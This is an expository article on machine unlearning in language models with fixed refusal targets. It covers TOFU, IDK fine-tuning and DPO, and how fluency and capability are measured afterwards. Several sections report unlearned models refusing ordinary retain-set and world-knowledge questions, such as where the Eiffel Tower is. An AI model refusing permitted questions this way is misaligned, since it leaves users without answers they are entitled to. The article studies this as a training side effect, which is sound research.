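# Side effects of fixed refusal targets in language model unlearning on fluency and general capability

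## What a fixed refusal target is and what it can damage

Machine unlearning is further training that aims to remove chosen knowledge from a language model while leaving the rest intact. A common method is to take questions about the unwanted facts, replace the true answers with a refusal such as "I don't know", and train the model on the result. That refusal is a fixed refusal target, meaning that developers choose it in advance, as one string or a pool of similar ones. The method often works on those questions, but the parameters it changes also produce the model's other outputs. The model may therefore start refusing other questions, repeat words, produce gibberish after the refusal, or get worse at tasks unrelated to the removed facts.

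### Tokens, losses and two sets of data

A language model produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. From the question and whatever part of the answer already exists, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the calculation again. The probability of a whole answer $y$ to a question $x$ is therefore a product:

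$$p(y \mid x;\theta)=\prod_{t=1}^{T} p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t};\theta)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters, $T$ for the number of tokens in the answer, $y_t$ for the token at position $t$ and $y_{<t}$ for the tokens before it. Training on question-answer pairs adjusts $\theta$ to reduce the loss, $-\log p(y \mid x;\theta)$. Each token depends on the ones before it, so the opening of an answer strongly influences the rest. After outputting "I'm not", for example, a model is likely to continue with a refusal rather than somebody's job title.

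The demand for unlearning comes largely from privacy law. European and Californian rules include a right to be forgotten, which lets people ask a company to erase data about them. *TOFU* (Maini, Feng and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a private person who appears in only one Wikipedia article, but about whom a model may still be able to answer questions. *Unlearning That Lasts* (Singh, Müller and colleagues, 2025) adds dangerous information to what a model may need to unlearn. The clean solution would be to delete the offending text and train a new model from scratch, but this costs too much for a large model. *A Closer Look at Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (Yuan, Pang and colleagues, 2024) points out that it would also be hard to find every relevant passage in so much training text.

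So developers adjust the model they already have, and for that they need two collections of examples. The forget set, $D_F$, holds the questions and answers (or texts) whose content the model should no longer give out. The retain set, $D_R$, holds examples that the model should go on answering as before, often close in subject to the forget set. Singh and colleagues write the objective that most methods share as a weighted sum:

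$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=\lambda_F\,\mathcal{L}_F(\theta,D_F)+\lambda_R\,\mathcal{L}_R(\theta,D_R)$$

The forget loss $\mathcal{L}_F$ changes the model's behaviour on the forget set, the retain loss $\mathcal{L}_R$ holds the model to its earlier behaviour on the retain set, and the two weights $\lambda$ set the balance. The retain loss is usually either the ordinary training loss on the correct retain answers or a penalty on the KL divergence, which measures how much the changed model's token probabilities differ from the original model's.

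### The invented authors of TOFU

Much of the research uses the Task of Fictitious Unlearning (TOFU), a benchmark that Maini and colleagues published in January 2024. They had GPT-4 write profiles of 200 fictitious authors, with 20 questions and answers about each, and fine-tuned models on all of them. The benchmark offers three forget sets, of 2, 10 and 20 authors (1%, 5% and 10% of the data), and the remaining authors form the retain set. Two further sets of questions, about real authors and general world facts, are progressively less related to the forgotten material, so testers can see how far any damage extends.

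Because the authors are invented, facts about them appear nowhere in a model's original training text. Researchers can therefore fine-tune a second copy on the retain authors alone, with little compute, and see how a model behaves if it was never trained on the others. Maini and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the test less realistic, since the model learns these facts in a short final round of training, whereas it would have learned a real person's details during the long first one. The benchmark is still widely used, and *Grokked Models are Better Unlearners* (2025) calls it the de facto testbed for language models.

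We can compare the methods on one TOFU question, which asks what the parents of Hsiao Yun-Hwa, an invented author, do for a living. In her profile, her father is a civil engineer and her mother is unemployed.

### Pushing an answer away or putting a refusal in its place

Untargeted unlearning pushes the model away from the old answer without specifying what it should output instead. Its simplest form, gradient ascent, is ordinary training with the sign reversed:

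$$\mathcal{L}_{GA}=-\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D_F}\big[-\log p(y \mid x;\theta)\big]$$

Here $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the forget set. Each step makes "civil engineer" less probable after the question about Hsiao's parents. The formula doesn't favor any particular answer in its place, and the loss has no lower limit, so training can keep lowering the probability long after the model has stopped giving the fact. Singh and colleagues blame that missing limit for the severe decline in general ability under longer training. Yuan and colleagues print a sample from a model trained on TOFU with gradient ascent and a retain loss, which answers a question about the books of another invented author, Takashi Nakamura, with "Nak Nak Nak" and so on.

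Targeted unlearning specifies the new output. IDK fine-tuning (for "I don't know") is the plainest version. The developers keep each question from the forget set, discard its answer, draw a refusal at random from a pool $D_{IDK}$ and train the model on the new pair in the ordinary way:

$$\mathcal{L}_{IDK}=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D_F,\;y\sim D_{IDK}}\big[-\log p(y \mid x;\theta)\big]$$

The question about Hsiao's parents might now be paired with the answer "I'm not well-versed in that subject." The TOFU pool has 100 such sentences, some stiff ("My databases don't cover that information") and some chatty ("I'm drawing a blank on that one"). Singh and colleagues call this loss rejection tuning. Maini and colleagues call it preference optimization, which is confusing because the loss doesn't compare answers.

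Developers normally use direct preference optimization (DPO) to teach a model which of two responses people prefer. In unlearning, the refusal is the preferred answer and the original answer is the rejected one. For the question about Hsiao's parents, training raises the probability of "I'm not well-versed in that subject" relative to that of the sentence about the civil engineer, with both measured against a frozen copy of the model from before unlearning. Maini and colleagues found the original DPO objective unstable and hard to optimise, and used the plain supervised loss instead. Later researchers, including Yuan and colleagues, run both.

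The IDK loss has no term that lowers the old answer's probability, whereas the DPO loss does. Yuan and colleagues tested both on a Llama 3 model that was to forget 20 real people, using continued ordinary training as the retain loss in each case. Both resulting models answered the forget questions almost entirely with refusals, but the average probability per token of the correct answer was 0.39 before unlearning, 0.37 after IDK fine-tuning and 0.23 after DPO. This probability is calculated by supplying the earlier tokens of the correct answer at each step, so a model can refuse from its first word and still be able to continue the old answer if someone else begins it.

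### Why refusals, then?

The case for a refusal target is that it specifies what the model should say in place of the forgotten information. Gradient ascent and related methods leave the output on the forget set undefined, and Singh and colleagues note that such models tend to emit random tokens. Coherent output can be worse. In *Knowledge Sanitization of Large Language Models*, Ishibashi and Shimodaira (2023) give the example of a model that reveals John Smith's address as 1234 Oak Street and, after unlearning, gives 9876 Main Street, which protects the real address but misinforms whoever asked. In *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly*, Peleg, Singh and colleagues (2026) asked several unlearned models about a widely reported 2007 incident in Britney Spears's life, and a model unlearned without a target named a different scandal. They consider such uncontrolled output unacceptable on ethical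 and legal grounds.

Even a perfect unlearning method, which would yield a model exactly like one that had never seen the facts, can leave a model that still hallucinates. Yuan and colleagues tested TOFU's reference model, the copy trained only on the retain authors, by asking it the forget-set questions and having GPT-4o judge the responses. GPT-4o classed 74% of them as hallucinations, meaning plausible but false. For example, the model's answer about Hsiao Yun-Hwa's parents described her father as a renowned makeup artist and her mother as a research scientist.

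This considerably weakens the usual ideal, set by Maini and colleagues, that an unlearned model should match the reference model. By that standard an invented makeup artist is a success, but for a real person it would be a bad outcome. Yuan and colleagues argue that someone who has asked for removal cannot tell whether a wrong answer comes from the unlearning or from the model's ordinary unreliability, and may have to publish the facts they wanted hidden to correct it. A refusal avoids this problem but doesn't match the output of the reference model, which mostly does not refuse.

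More seriously, Maini and colleagues ask how anyone can know that the information is gone if a model always abstains when a certain name comes up. The probabilities that survived IDK fine-tuning suggest that much of it may remain. Refusals are not the only way to avoid plausible falsehoods. Yuan and colleagues also propose an untargeted method that pushes the model towards equal probabilities for all tokens, so that it produces obvious nonsense on the forget set. They grant that refusals are friendlier to the user.

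### From one phrase to a hundred

Ishibashi and Shimodaira introduced their version in September 2023 and called it knowledge sanitization, by analogy with blacking out passages in a confidential document before release. They used TriviaQA, a large set of trivia questions, and picked five answers at a time for the model to forget, such as "Rudyard Kipling". For each answer, they took 16 training questions and replaced the answer with "I don't know." They mixed these 80 pairs with ordinary trivia questions in a ratio of 15 to 85. They found that "I don't know" worked better than the other phrases they tried, such as "I cannot provide an answer".

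On the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model, accuracy on the questions to be forgotten fell from 74.0% to 7.0%, while accuracy on other trivia questions stayed nearly the same, going from 49.9% to 49.8%. When the researchers left out the ordinary questions and trained on refusals alone, accuracy on the other trivia questions fell to 11.8%. They had expected a result like this because a model trained only on refusals cannot tell which questions to refuse.

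Even in the successful run, the sanitized LLaMA gave the refusal phrase on 10.2% of the trivia questions it should still have answered. Accuracy did not suffer because the refusals replaced wrong answers, whose share fell from 50.1% to 40.0%, which is arguably an improvement. A second model, GPT-J, dropped from 65.5% to 55.5% accuracy on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions, after the full procedure. Its accuracy stayed at 65.1% after training on refusals alone, so the ordinary trivia questions in the training mix seem a more likely cause of the drop than the refusals.

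Four months later, Maini and colleagues replaced the single phrase with their pool of 100 refusals and made refusal training one of TOFU's four baseline methods. All four somewhat reduced the models' general usefulness. Later work has used both single phrases and pools. *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) describes a pool of 100 templates, translated for each language, whose variety is meant to keep the model from fixing on one refusal pattern. Singh and colleagues used a single string, "No idea", and changed the loss function instead.

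### Four kinds of damage

Peleg and colleagues describe the underlying difficulty as an asymmetry. The facts to forget are few, but the model must forget them however a question is phrased, while the knowledge to keep is everything else, which no retain set can list. Maini and colleagues observe that unlearning calls for a sort of deliberate overfitting, in which a training procedure designed to generalise has to change the model's answers about one author and nobody else. They are not surprised that removing invented biographies can make a model get questions about Barack Obama wrong. Four side effects recur with refusal targets.

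Over-refusal, which some papers call excessive ignorance, means refusing questions outside the forget set that the model should answer. For example, TOFU's retain set includes a question about a romance author from Kingston, Jamaica, whose correct answer is the invented writer Jordan Sinclair. Yuan and colleagues used IDK fine-tuning with a retain loss to unlearn 20 other authors, and the resulting model answered this question with "That's a mystery to me as well." Their DPO model answered "I'm not sure." Both answers are fluent and polite, so a reader who did not know about the training would have no reason to suspect a problem.

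Repetition is easier to spot. A model may answer correctly and then get stuck, as when one of Yuan and colleagues' models placed the Eiffel Tower in Paris and went on with "Its work as a work work work work". That model had undergone gradient ascent, so the sample shows what the symptom looks like but is not evidence that refusal training causes it. However, Singh and colleagues report that single-token repetition also degraded the responses of a model taught a refusal string with KL divergence, the loss they compare with their own.

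A model trained toward a fixed refusal can produce gibberish on forget-set questions, where it should refuse. Peleg and colleagues asked about Britney Spears using a model that had learned to output "No idea". It began "No doubt's lead singer, Gwen Stefani" and then started the phrase over again. The model produced the first word of the refusal but followed it with "doubt" instead of "idea", which made the name of a rock band, and each later token followed plausibly from the one before. The output did not reveal the information the model was meant to forget, but nobody would accept it as a refusal.

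Loss of general task performance means the model gets worse at other things it used to do well, such as arithmetic, reasoning, trivia and following instructions. A small example comes from the same "No idea" method, used this time to make a model forget the Challenger space shuttle disaster of 1986. Peleg and colleagues asked which letter in "Challenger" is the first to appear a second time. The original Llama model correctly answered L, but the unlearned one denied that the word has a double l. Spelling has nothing to do with the disaster, but they attribute the error to the training data, where the word "Challenger" occurred only in questions to forget.

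## How fluency and general capability are measured after unlearning

Each kind of damage needs a different test. Counting words can detect an answer that repeats one word over and over, but not an unnecessary refusal such as "That's a mystery to me as well". Most papers therefore report several measures, and a model can do well on some while failing others badly.

### Overlap with the correct answer

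Benchmarks such as TOFU rely heavily on ROUGE, which counts the words that a model's answer shares with a correct one. The usual variant, ROUGE-L, finds the longest series of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. Yuan and colleagues use its recall, which divides the length of that series by the length of the correct answer:

$$\text{ROUGE-L recall}=\frac{\mathrm{LCS}(g,y)}{|y|}$$

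Here $g$ is the model's answer, $y$ is the correct answer, and LCS is the length of their longest common subsequence. Researchers want a high value on the retain set and a low one on the forget set.

Word overlap is a poor measure of whether two answers mean the same thing. Singh and colleagues score answers against the reference "The capital of France is Paris." The answer "Paris is the capital of France" gets 0.5, while "The capital of France is Marseille" gets 0.83, even though its one wrong word makes it false.

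Text that the model adds after the answer doesn't lower recall either. The response that placed the Eiffel Tower in Paris and then repeated "work" has a perfect recall of 1. In another sample from Yuan and colleagues, the model is asked how many novels the invented author Yevgeny Grimkov has published. The correct number is nine, but the model said five and then listed titles, two of them twice. Its response still contains seven of the eight words in the correct answer, in the right order, so its recall is 0.88.

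On the forget set, a refusal, a false answer and a string of nonsense can all score low, so we can't tell from a low score which of them the model produced. A model that lacks the facts can also score well above zero. TOFU's reference model, which was never trained on the forget-set authors, averages 0.41 on questions about them, probably because a full-sentence answer reuses words from the question.

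Two other TOFU measures don't use generated text at all. Probability is the average that the model assigns to each token of the correct answer, given the tokens before it:

$$P(y \mid x)=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t};\theta)$$

The truth ratio compares this value for several wrong answers $\hat{y}_i$ with its value for a rewording $\tilde{y}$ of the correct one:

$$\mathrm{TR}=\frac{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}P(\hat{y}_i \mid x)}{P(\tilde{y} \mid x)}$$

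The ratio should be well below 1 for a model that knows the fact and near 1 for a model that doesn't. Both measures can reveal knowledge that a refusal hides. For the same reason, they can make a model that over-refuses on the retain set look less damaged than it is.

### Repeated words

Yuan and colleagues added normalized token entropy to catch loops that ROUGE misses. It measures how varied the tokens in an answer are:

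$$\mathrm{TE}(g)=\frac{H(g)}{\log_2 L},\qquad H(g)=-\sum_{i=1}^{m} q_i\log_2 q_i$$

The answer $g$ has $L$ tokens, $m$ of them distinct, and $q_i$ is the fraction of the answer made up of the $i$-th distinct token. $H(g)$ is the entropy in bits, and $\log_2 L$ is the highest entropy possible for an answer of that length, so the result lies between 0 and 1.

Suppose a model gets stuck on its refusal and outputs "No idea No idea No idea No idea", with one token per word. That makes eight tokens of two kinds, each accounting for half the answer:

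$$\mathrm{TE}=\frac{-(0.5\log_2 0.5+0.5\log_2 0.5)}{\log_2 8}=\frac{1}{3}\approx 0.33$$

The reply "Sorry, I don't know" has four different tokens, again counting one per word and ignoring the comma. Each makes up a quarter of the answer, so the entropy is 2 bits. Dividing by $\log_2 4 = 2$ gives a score of 1, the highest possible. A model could give this reply to every question on the retain set and still score 1, so token entropy detects loops but not over-refusal. It also ignores word order, so a random list of different words would score 1 as well.

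Singh and colleagues and Peleg and colleagues use a repetitiveness score based on two-word and three-word sequences:

$$\mathrm{Rep}=w_2H_2+w_3H_3,\qquad H_n=-\sum_{s} f_n(s)\log_2 f_n(s)$$

Here $s$ runs over the distinct sequences of $n$ words, $f_n(s)$ is the fraction of all $n$-word sequences that are $s$, and $w_2$ and $w_3$ are fixed weights. Despite the name, a low score means a lot of repetition. Repeated sequences are a better sign of a loop than repeated single words, since ordinary English often repeats "the" but seldom repeats a whole phrase. Both groups compute the score on responses to AlpacaEval, a collection of general instructions for testing chat models.

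Nothing in this formula corrects for length. "No idea" four times over contains six three-word sequences of two kinds, which gives 1 bit. "Sorry, I don't know" contains only two three-word sequences, and they also give 1 bit. A fall in the score may therefore mean that the model has started to write shorter answers and not that it has started to loop. The numbers are also hard to compare between papers. The same untouched Llama 3.2 model with 3 billion parameters scores 637 in the paper by Singh and colleagues and 752 in the one by Peleg and colleagues. (Values in the hundreds suggest that the researchers multiply the entropy by 100.)

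### Meaning and fact

Embedding similarity compares what the model says after unlearning with what it said before. Yuan and colleagues pass both answers through Sentence-BERT, a model that turns a sentence into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that sentences with similar meanings get similar lists. They then take the cosine of the angle between the two lists and set negative values to zero:

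$$\mathrm{CS}=\max\big(0,\cos(e(g_{\text{before}}),e(g_{\text{after}}))\big)$$

The made-up titles after the answer about Grimkov lower this score but don't change ROUGE. An unnecessary refusal should lower it too. However, the score compares the unlearned model's output only with the original model's output, so an unlearned model that repeats the original's error gets the highest score. The two embeddings may also stay close together when only a number in the answer changes.

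The entailment score checks facts. One text entails another if a person who read the first would normally conclude that the second is probably true. Yuan and colleagues give a pre-trained classifier the model's output and the correct answer for each question, and report the share of pairs that it labels as entailment:

$$\mathrm{ES}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\big[g(x_i)\Rightarrow y_i\big]$$

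One forget-set question asks for an author born in Kuwait City on a certain date. The correct name is Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti, and an unlearned model answered Fatima Al-Sabah, which counts as a contradiction. A refusal makes no claim about the author, so it shouldn't count as entailment either. Over-refusal therefore lowers the entailment score on the retain set, but so do ordinary mistakes, and the score alone doesn't distinguish them. A correct answer that ends in repeated text may still pass because it contains the fact.

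Yuan and colleagues combine these measures into two scores. One of them, model utility, is the harmonic mean of all six measures on the retain set: ROUGE, probability, truth ratio, token entropy, embedding similarity and entailment. Before taking the mean, they convert the truth ratio so that higher is better.

$$\mathrm{MU}=\frac{6}{\sum_{k=1}^{6} 1/m_k}$$

A harmonic mean drops sharply if any one of its parts is low. With five measures at 0.9 and one at 0.1, the harmonic mean is 0.39, while the ordinary average is 0.77. Good scores on other measures therefore can't make up for bad looping on the retain set. The second total, forget efficacy, is 1 minus the ordinary average on the forget set. It leaves out token entropy, which doesn't involve a correct answer, so it doesn't penalise looping.

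### Language models as judges

To avoid the problems with ROUGE, Singh and colleagues show Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash the question, the correct answer and the unlearned model's response, and ask it for a yes or no on whether the response is correct. For the retain set they average the verdicts over each question and several paraphrases. For the forget set they use worst-case forget accuracy:

$$\mathcal{J}_W=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\max_{v} c(i,v)$$

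The value $c(i,v)$ is 1 if the model answers version $v$ of question $i$ correctly and 0 otherwise, so a single correct answer is enough for the fact to count as known. On their own dataset, the researchers use 15 paraphrases of each question. They also ask each paraphrase after three solved questions from the retain set, which encourages the model to answer. Compared with asking each question once, this raised measured knowledge by 31 percentage points for the original Llama model and by 43 for one unlearned model. *Learning What to Forget* (Yüce, Nikolaou and Flammarion, 2026) follows the same approach in its evaluation.

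To test the judge's reliability, Singh and colleagues gave six people 360 responses with the judge's verdicts and asked whether each verdict was right. All six gave the same answer for 96.7% of the responses, and pairs of annotators agreed 97.8% of the time on average. These figures measure agreement among the annotators, who had already seen the verdicts, which may have swayed them. Singh and colleagues also compared the verdicts directly with the human judgments and found a close match, much closer than for ROUGE. Rewording the judge's prompt did not change the forget accuracies they checked, and switching to a newer Gemini model changed them by at most one point.

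That is fairly good evidence that a language model can decide whether an answer contains a particular date or name. It is much weaker evidence that a model can recognise gibberish or rate the general quality of a response, which the annotators didn't check.

Win rate depends on exactly that kind of rating. A judge reads the original model's response and the unlearned model's response to the same AlpacaEval instruction and gives each a score from 1 to 10, taking into account helpfulness, relevance, accuracy and detail. The higher score wins, and Singh and colleagues count a tie as half a win:

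$$\mathrm{WR}=\frac{\text{wins}+0.5\times\text{ties}}{\text{wins}+\text{losses}+\text{ties}}$$

A win rate of 0.5 means that the unlearned model is as good as the original, and a lower value means that it is worse. Because the judge reads whole responses, loops, irrelevance and needless refusals can all lower the win rate, but the score doesn't show which of them caused a loss.

The main results use 300 instructions, which gives a standard error of up to about 0.03, and many of the secondary results use 100, which gives up to 0.05, so small differences mean little. Peleg and colleagues run a similar comparison on 100 responses and call the result relative generation quality.

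Singh and colleagues leave separate tests of reasoning and truthfulness out of their main results because they think response quality already covers both. This seems to overestimate how much win rate captures. A judge can notice a loss of reasoning ability only if the instructions call for reasoning, and an overall score may hide a decline in one skill.

### Refusals and gibberish

The easiest way to detect over-refusal is to measure the refusal rate, which is the fraction of responses that are refusals. A model trained to refuse should have a high refusal rate on the forget set, but its rate on the retain set should be no higher than before unlearning.

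Refusals can be hard to recognise because a model may not use the exact phrase it was trained to give. Singh and colleagues checked 4,000 responses to retain questions from a model trained to say "No idea". None contained that phrase, so a search for it would have found no over-refusal, but 3.4% of the responses were refusals in other words and another 0.8% repeated fragments of a refusal.

The gibberish rate is the share of responses that a judge or classifier marks as incoherent, looping or meaningless. Peleg and colleagues report it for questions about the forgotten topics. *Contrastive Representation Shaping for LLM Unlearning* (Tang and Khanna, 2026) reports a graded score, the probability that a publicly available gibberish detector assigns to the label "clean". A fluent falsehood or an unwarranted refusal should also pass as clean, so clean text isn't necessarily a good answer.

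For this reason, some researchers check for refusal and coherence together. *DRAGON* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that leaves the model's parameters unchanged and puts instructions before questions the model should not answer. Its refusal quality measure has three parts: the response's highest cosine similarity to a set of refusal templates, the refusal rate according to a trained classifier, and a score from the same gibberish detector. Under this measure, a model that outputs "No idea" followed by a page of nonsense should score lower because of the nonsense. However, a good result on harmful questions does not show how often the model refuses harmless ones.

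### Exams and other tasks

General knowledge is usually a matter of MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice exam questions on many subjects. The test software looks at the probabilities the model gives to the available options and takes the highest as its answer:

$$\hat{o}=\arg\max_{o\in\{A,B,C,D\}} p(o \mid x;\theta)$$

MMLU can be scored without the model writing anything, by comparing the probabilities it gives to the four answer options. Suppose unlearning has made a model so likely to refuse that it gives the word "No" a probability of 0.90 at the start of its answer, with 0.04 for option B and 0.02 for each of the other options. In a conversation, this model would almost always begin with "No". On MMLU, its answer is counted as B because B is the most probable of the four options, and it gets the mark if B is correct. Its score would be the same even if it couldn't write a second sentence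 without looping.

Singh and colleagues found that with SimNPO, an untargeted method, MMLU accuracy fell only from 59.6% to 57.7%, while the repetitiveness score collapsed from 637 to 101 and the win rate was 0.10. They still report MMLU to allow comparison with older papers, but advise against using it to judge a model's usefulness.

Tests that require the model to write out an answer are more demanding, because a wrong step in a calculation or a loop in a piece of code usually makes the answer fail. Tang and Khanna compared SimNPO with and without an extra training term of their own, using 13 scores from tests that included MMLU, school mathematics, programming, truthfulness and instruction following. Eight scores rose with the extra term, and the largest fall was 0.037, or about six of the 164 problems on a programming test. No difference with a published standard error exceeded 1.2 standard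 errors. This is reasonable evidence that the extra term does little further harm to general ability. But both models had been through unlearning, so the figures don't show how much ability was lost relative to the original model.

If removal requests keep arriving, a developer may have to unlearn many times. Wang and colleagues propose a dynamic utility score for this situation, where $u_i$ is the model's utility after step $i$ of $T$:

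$$\mathrm{DUS}=1-\frac{\sum_{i=1}^{T-1}|u_{i+1}-u_i|}{T-1}$$

If utility goes from 0.6 to 0.5 to 0.4, the score is 0.9. The score measures only stability, so a model that lost most of its utility at the first step and then stayed at that level would get a perfect 1. An improvement lowers the score as much as a decline of the same size. Wang and colleagues therefore present it as a supplement to ordinary utility scores.

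### Broken text that counts as forgetting

Forget measures check whether the old answer has gone, so a model that can no longer write can easily pass them. In tests by Singh and colleagues, gradient ascent reached a worst-case forget accuracy of 0%, the best possible, but its win rate was 0 and its repetitiveness score was 0.0.

Tang and Khanna examined this problem in their own results. Their training term pushes the model's internal representations of forget-set texts away from those of retain-set texts, and a weight $\lambda$ controls how hard it pushes. They measure forgetting as progress from the model before unlearning towards a reference model that never saw the forget set. For each measure $m$, such as ROUGE on the forget set, the progress is:

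$$\mathrm{Prog}(m)=\min\left(1,\frac{|m_{\text{unlearned}}-m_{\text{before}}|}{|m_{\text{reference}}-m_{\text{before}}|}\right)$$

Suppose ROUGE is 0.9 before unlearning and 0.4 for the reference model. An unlearned model that writes fluent wrong answers and scores 0.4 gets the full progress score of 1. A model that writes gibberish with no words in common with the correct answers also gets 1, because its ROUGE drops by 0.9, which is 1.8 times the 0.5 drop needed to match the reference model, and the formula caps the result at 1. The overall unlearning score is the harmonic mean of the combined forget measures and model utility on the retain set.

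The researchers then generated answers to all 400 questions in the TOFU forget set with several values of $\lambda$. They searched the answers for refusal phrases, ran the gibberish detector, and calculated the share of each answer's four-token sequences that were copies of the most common one.

| Weight $\lambda$ | Unlearning score | Probability of "clean" text | Share of the most common four-token sequence | Refusal rate |
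|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.688 | 0.868 | 0.056 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 0.766 | 0.887 | 0.076 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.781 | 0.781 | 0.228 | 0 |
| 1.0 | 0.785 | 0.585 | 0.474 | 0 |
| 2.0 | 0.780 | 0.481 | 0.618 | 0 |

The model did not refuse under any configuration. This is unsurprising, since its training included no refusals to imitate, and Tang and Khanna say that refusals would require IDK-style targets. More importantly, at $\lambda = 1$, which has the best unlearning score, a single four-token sequence makes up on average nearly half of the four-token sequences in an answer. Anyone who chose a model by its unlearning score would pick this one over the much more coherent model at $\lambda = 0.3$.

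Tang and Khanna acknowledge that their forget score does not measure whether the output is usable, but they argue that the improvement at $\lambda=1$ is real because it also appears in tests of privacy and relearning. To test relearning, they retrained each model on 40 forget-set examples and measured how quickly the old answers came back. The model at $\lambda=1$ had a recovery score of 0.241, compared with 0.310 without the extra term (lower is better), but the model at $\lambda=0.3$ did best, at 0.212. The argument therefore supports using the extra term, but gives little reason to increase $\lambda$ until the text becomes incoherent.

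### Which prompts the measures use

Much of the apparent disagreement between measures comes from the prompts. The table shows where the papers above usually apply each one.

| Prompts | Measures |
|---|---|
| Forget-set questions | Worst-case forget accuracy, forget efficacy, gibberish rate, refusal rate |
| Retain-set questions | Token entropy, model utility, retain accuracy, refusal rate |
| General instructions from AlpacaEval | Repetitiveness score, win rate |
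| Exam questions and tasks | MMLU, mathematics, programming |

An unlearned model can score close to the original on general tests and still produce gibberish when questioned about the forgotten topics. Peleg and colleagues used GradDiff, which combines gradient ascent with a retain loss, to make a Llama model forget four topics one after another. The model's responses to questions about those topics were gibberish 84.1% of the time. Its MMLU accuracy was 57.2%, against 58.0% for the original, and its repetitiveness score on AlpacaEval was 722, against 752. Neither test included questions about the forgotten topics, so neither revealed the problem.

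Response length also matters. Singh and colleagues stop the model after 50 tokens on their factual questions because the correct answers are only a few words long. These questions therefore won't show whether an answer that starts well degenerates later.

Even within the retain set, results depend on how close the questions are to the forgotten topic. Peleg and colleagues tested six methods on the Challenger disaster, using training data that had no questions about the rest of the shuttle's history. Five of the six unlearned models stayed within two points of the original model's 86% on general knowledge. On questions about the shuttle itself, such as the year of its first flight, the original model scored 44% and all six unlearned models scored 16% or less.

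## Invented authors: refusals spread to questions that should be answered

In TOFU, the questions to forget closely resemble the questions to keep. Maini and colleagues used a single prompt for all the profiles, which covered each author's birthplace, gender, year of birth, genre, awards, parents' jobs and books. Many questions in the forget set therefore nearly match one in the retain set, often differing only in the author's name, and the model must learn to refuse the first while still answering the second.

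Models trained with IDK fine-tuning or DPO to forget 2 of the 200 invented authors refuse some questions they should answer. When trained to forget 10 or 20, they refuse most questions of every kind, including those about real people and well-known facts.

### The first results

Maini and colleagues tried refusal training on two models, Llama-2-7B and the smaller Phi-1.5. Their loss adds the IDK loss on the forget set to the ordinary training loss on retain examples. They wanted the computation needed for unlearning to depend only on the size of the forget set, so each pass goes through that set once and uses no more retain examples than there are forget questions. Five passes in batches of 32 come to about 6 updates for forgetting 2 authors, 31 for 10 and 62 for 20. Because models train longer on the larger tasks, comparing tasks can't separate the effect of forgetting more authors from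 the effect of more training.

To judge forgetting, they calculated the truth ratio for every forget-set question on each unlearned model and on the reference model. They then compared the two models' ratios with a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, a test of whether two sets of numbers could come from the same distribution. They call the p-value forget quality. A value above 0.05 means the test found no significant difference between the two models' truth ratios.

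When the Llama models had 2 authors to forget, their usefulness hardly changed under any of the four baseline methods, but forget quality never rose above 0.01. With 10 or 20 authors, usefulness dropped severely. During refusal training, usefulness first fell sharply while forget quality improved, then slowly recovered while forget quality got worse again. Maini and colleagues suspect that this happened because the training balanced its two losses unstably.

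Forget quality is a poor measure of refusal training. The IDK loss doesn't act directly on the probabilities used to compute the truth ratio, so a model could refuse every question about an author and still fail the forget-quality test.

### Fluent answers with nothing in them

Yuan and colleagues repeated the experiment with the same training settings and the Llama 2 model that the TOFU team had released. They combined IDK fine-tuning and DPO with the ordinary retain loss and measured the output in more detail. The table gives the results after five passes. Model utility here is the harmonic mean of 18 numbers, the six measures on each of three sets: the retain set, questions about real authors and questions about world facts.

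| Method | Authors to forget | ROUGE, forget set | ROUGE, retain set | Probability of correct answer per token, retain set | Model utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IDK | 2 | 0.01 | 0.47 | 0.94 | 0.67 |
| IDK | 10 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.74 | 0.00 |
| IDK | 20 | 0.01 | 0.14 | 0.83 | 0.06 |
| DPO | 2 | 0.36 | 0.89 | 0.97 | 0.76 |
| DPO | 10 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.60 | 0.00 |
| DPO | 20 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.61 | 0.00 |

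Even with 2 authors, IDK fine-tuning did a lot of harm. Its retain-set ROUGE of 0.47 suggests that the model could no longer correctly answer about half of the questions it should have. DPO looks much better on this task, but its forget-set ROUGE of 0.36 shows that, after so few updates, the model hadn't fully learned to refuse, and refusals hadn't spread to the retain set either.

With 10 authors, both methods left the model with almost no correct answers on the retain set. During IDK fine-tuning, ROUGE on the retain set fell at almost the same rate as ROUGE on the forget set.

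The output was still readable. Token entropy on the retain set was at least 0.94 in all six runs, and above 0.999 for DPO with 10 or 20 authors. In the printed samples, these models answered retain questions with template refusals.

The models also refused questions that have little to do with invented authors. When Maini and colleagues tested gradient ascent with a retain loss on 10 authors, the damage shrank with distance from the forget set. ROUGE fell sharply on the retain set, less on real authors and hardly at all on world facts. Refusal training did not follow this pattern. After IDK fine-tuning on 10 authors, ROUGE was 0.01 on real authors and 0.00 on world facts, which include a question about where to find the Eiffel Tower. DPO kept 0.27 on world facts but only 0.01 on real authors.

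With 20 authors, IDK fine-tuning even reversed the order. The model scored 0.14 on the retain set, 0.02 on real authors and 0.03 on world facts, so it answered more questions about invented people than about real ones. A likely reason is that the retain loss used only examples about invented authors, so the model practiced answering those questions, but not questions about the real world, while it was learning to refuse.

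### Why a refusal spreads

Yuan and colleagues explain over-refusal by the similarity of the two sets, and a single training step shows how this would work. Suppose the step makes a refusal $r$ more probable on a forget-set question $x_F$. It moves the parameters a small distance $\eta$ along the gradient of $\log p(r \mid x_F;\theta)$. To a first approximation, the effect on the same refusal for a retain-set question $x_R$ is:

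$$\Delta \log p(r \mid x_R;\theta)\approx \eta\;\nabla_\theta \log p(r \mid x_R;\theta)\cdot\nabla_\theta \log p(r \mid x_F;\theta)$$

The product is positive if the same parameter changes make the refusal more probable on both questions. This is likely for two questions that differ only in a name. It may also be true for questions with less in common, because the simple rule "refuse when someone asks a question" fits all the training examples except the retain examples.

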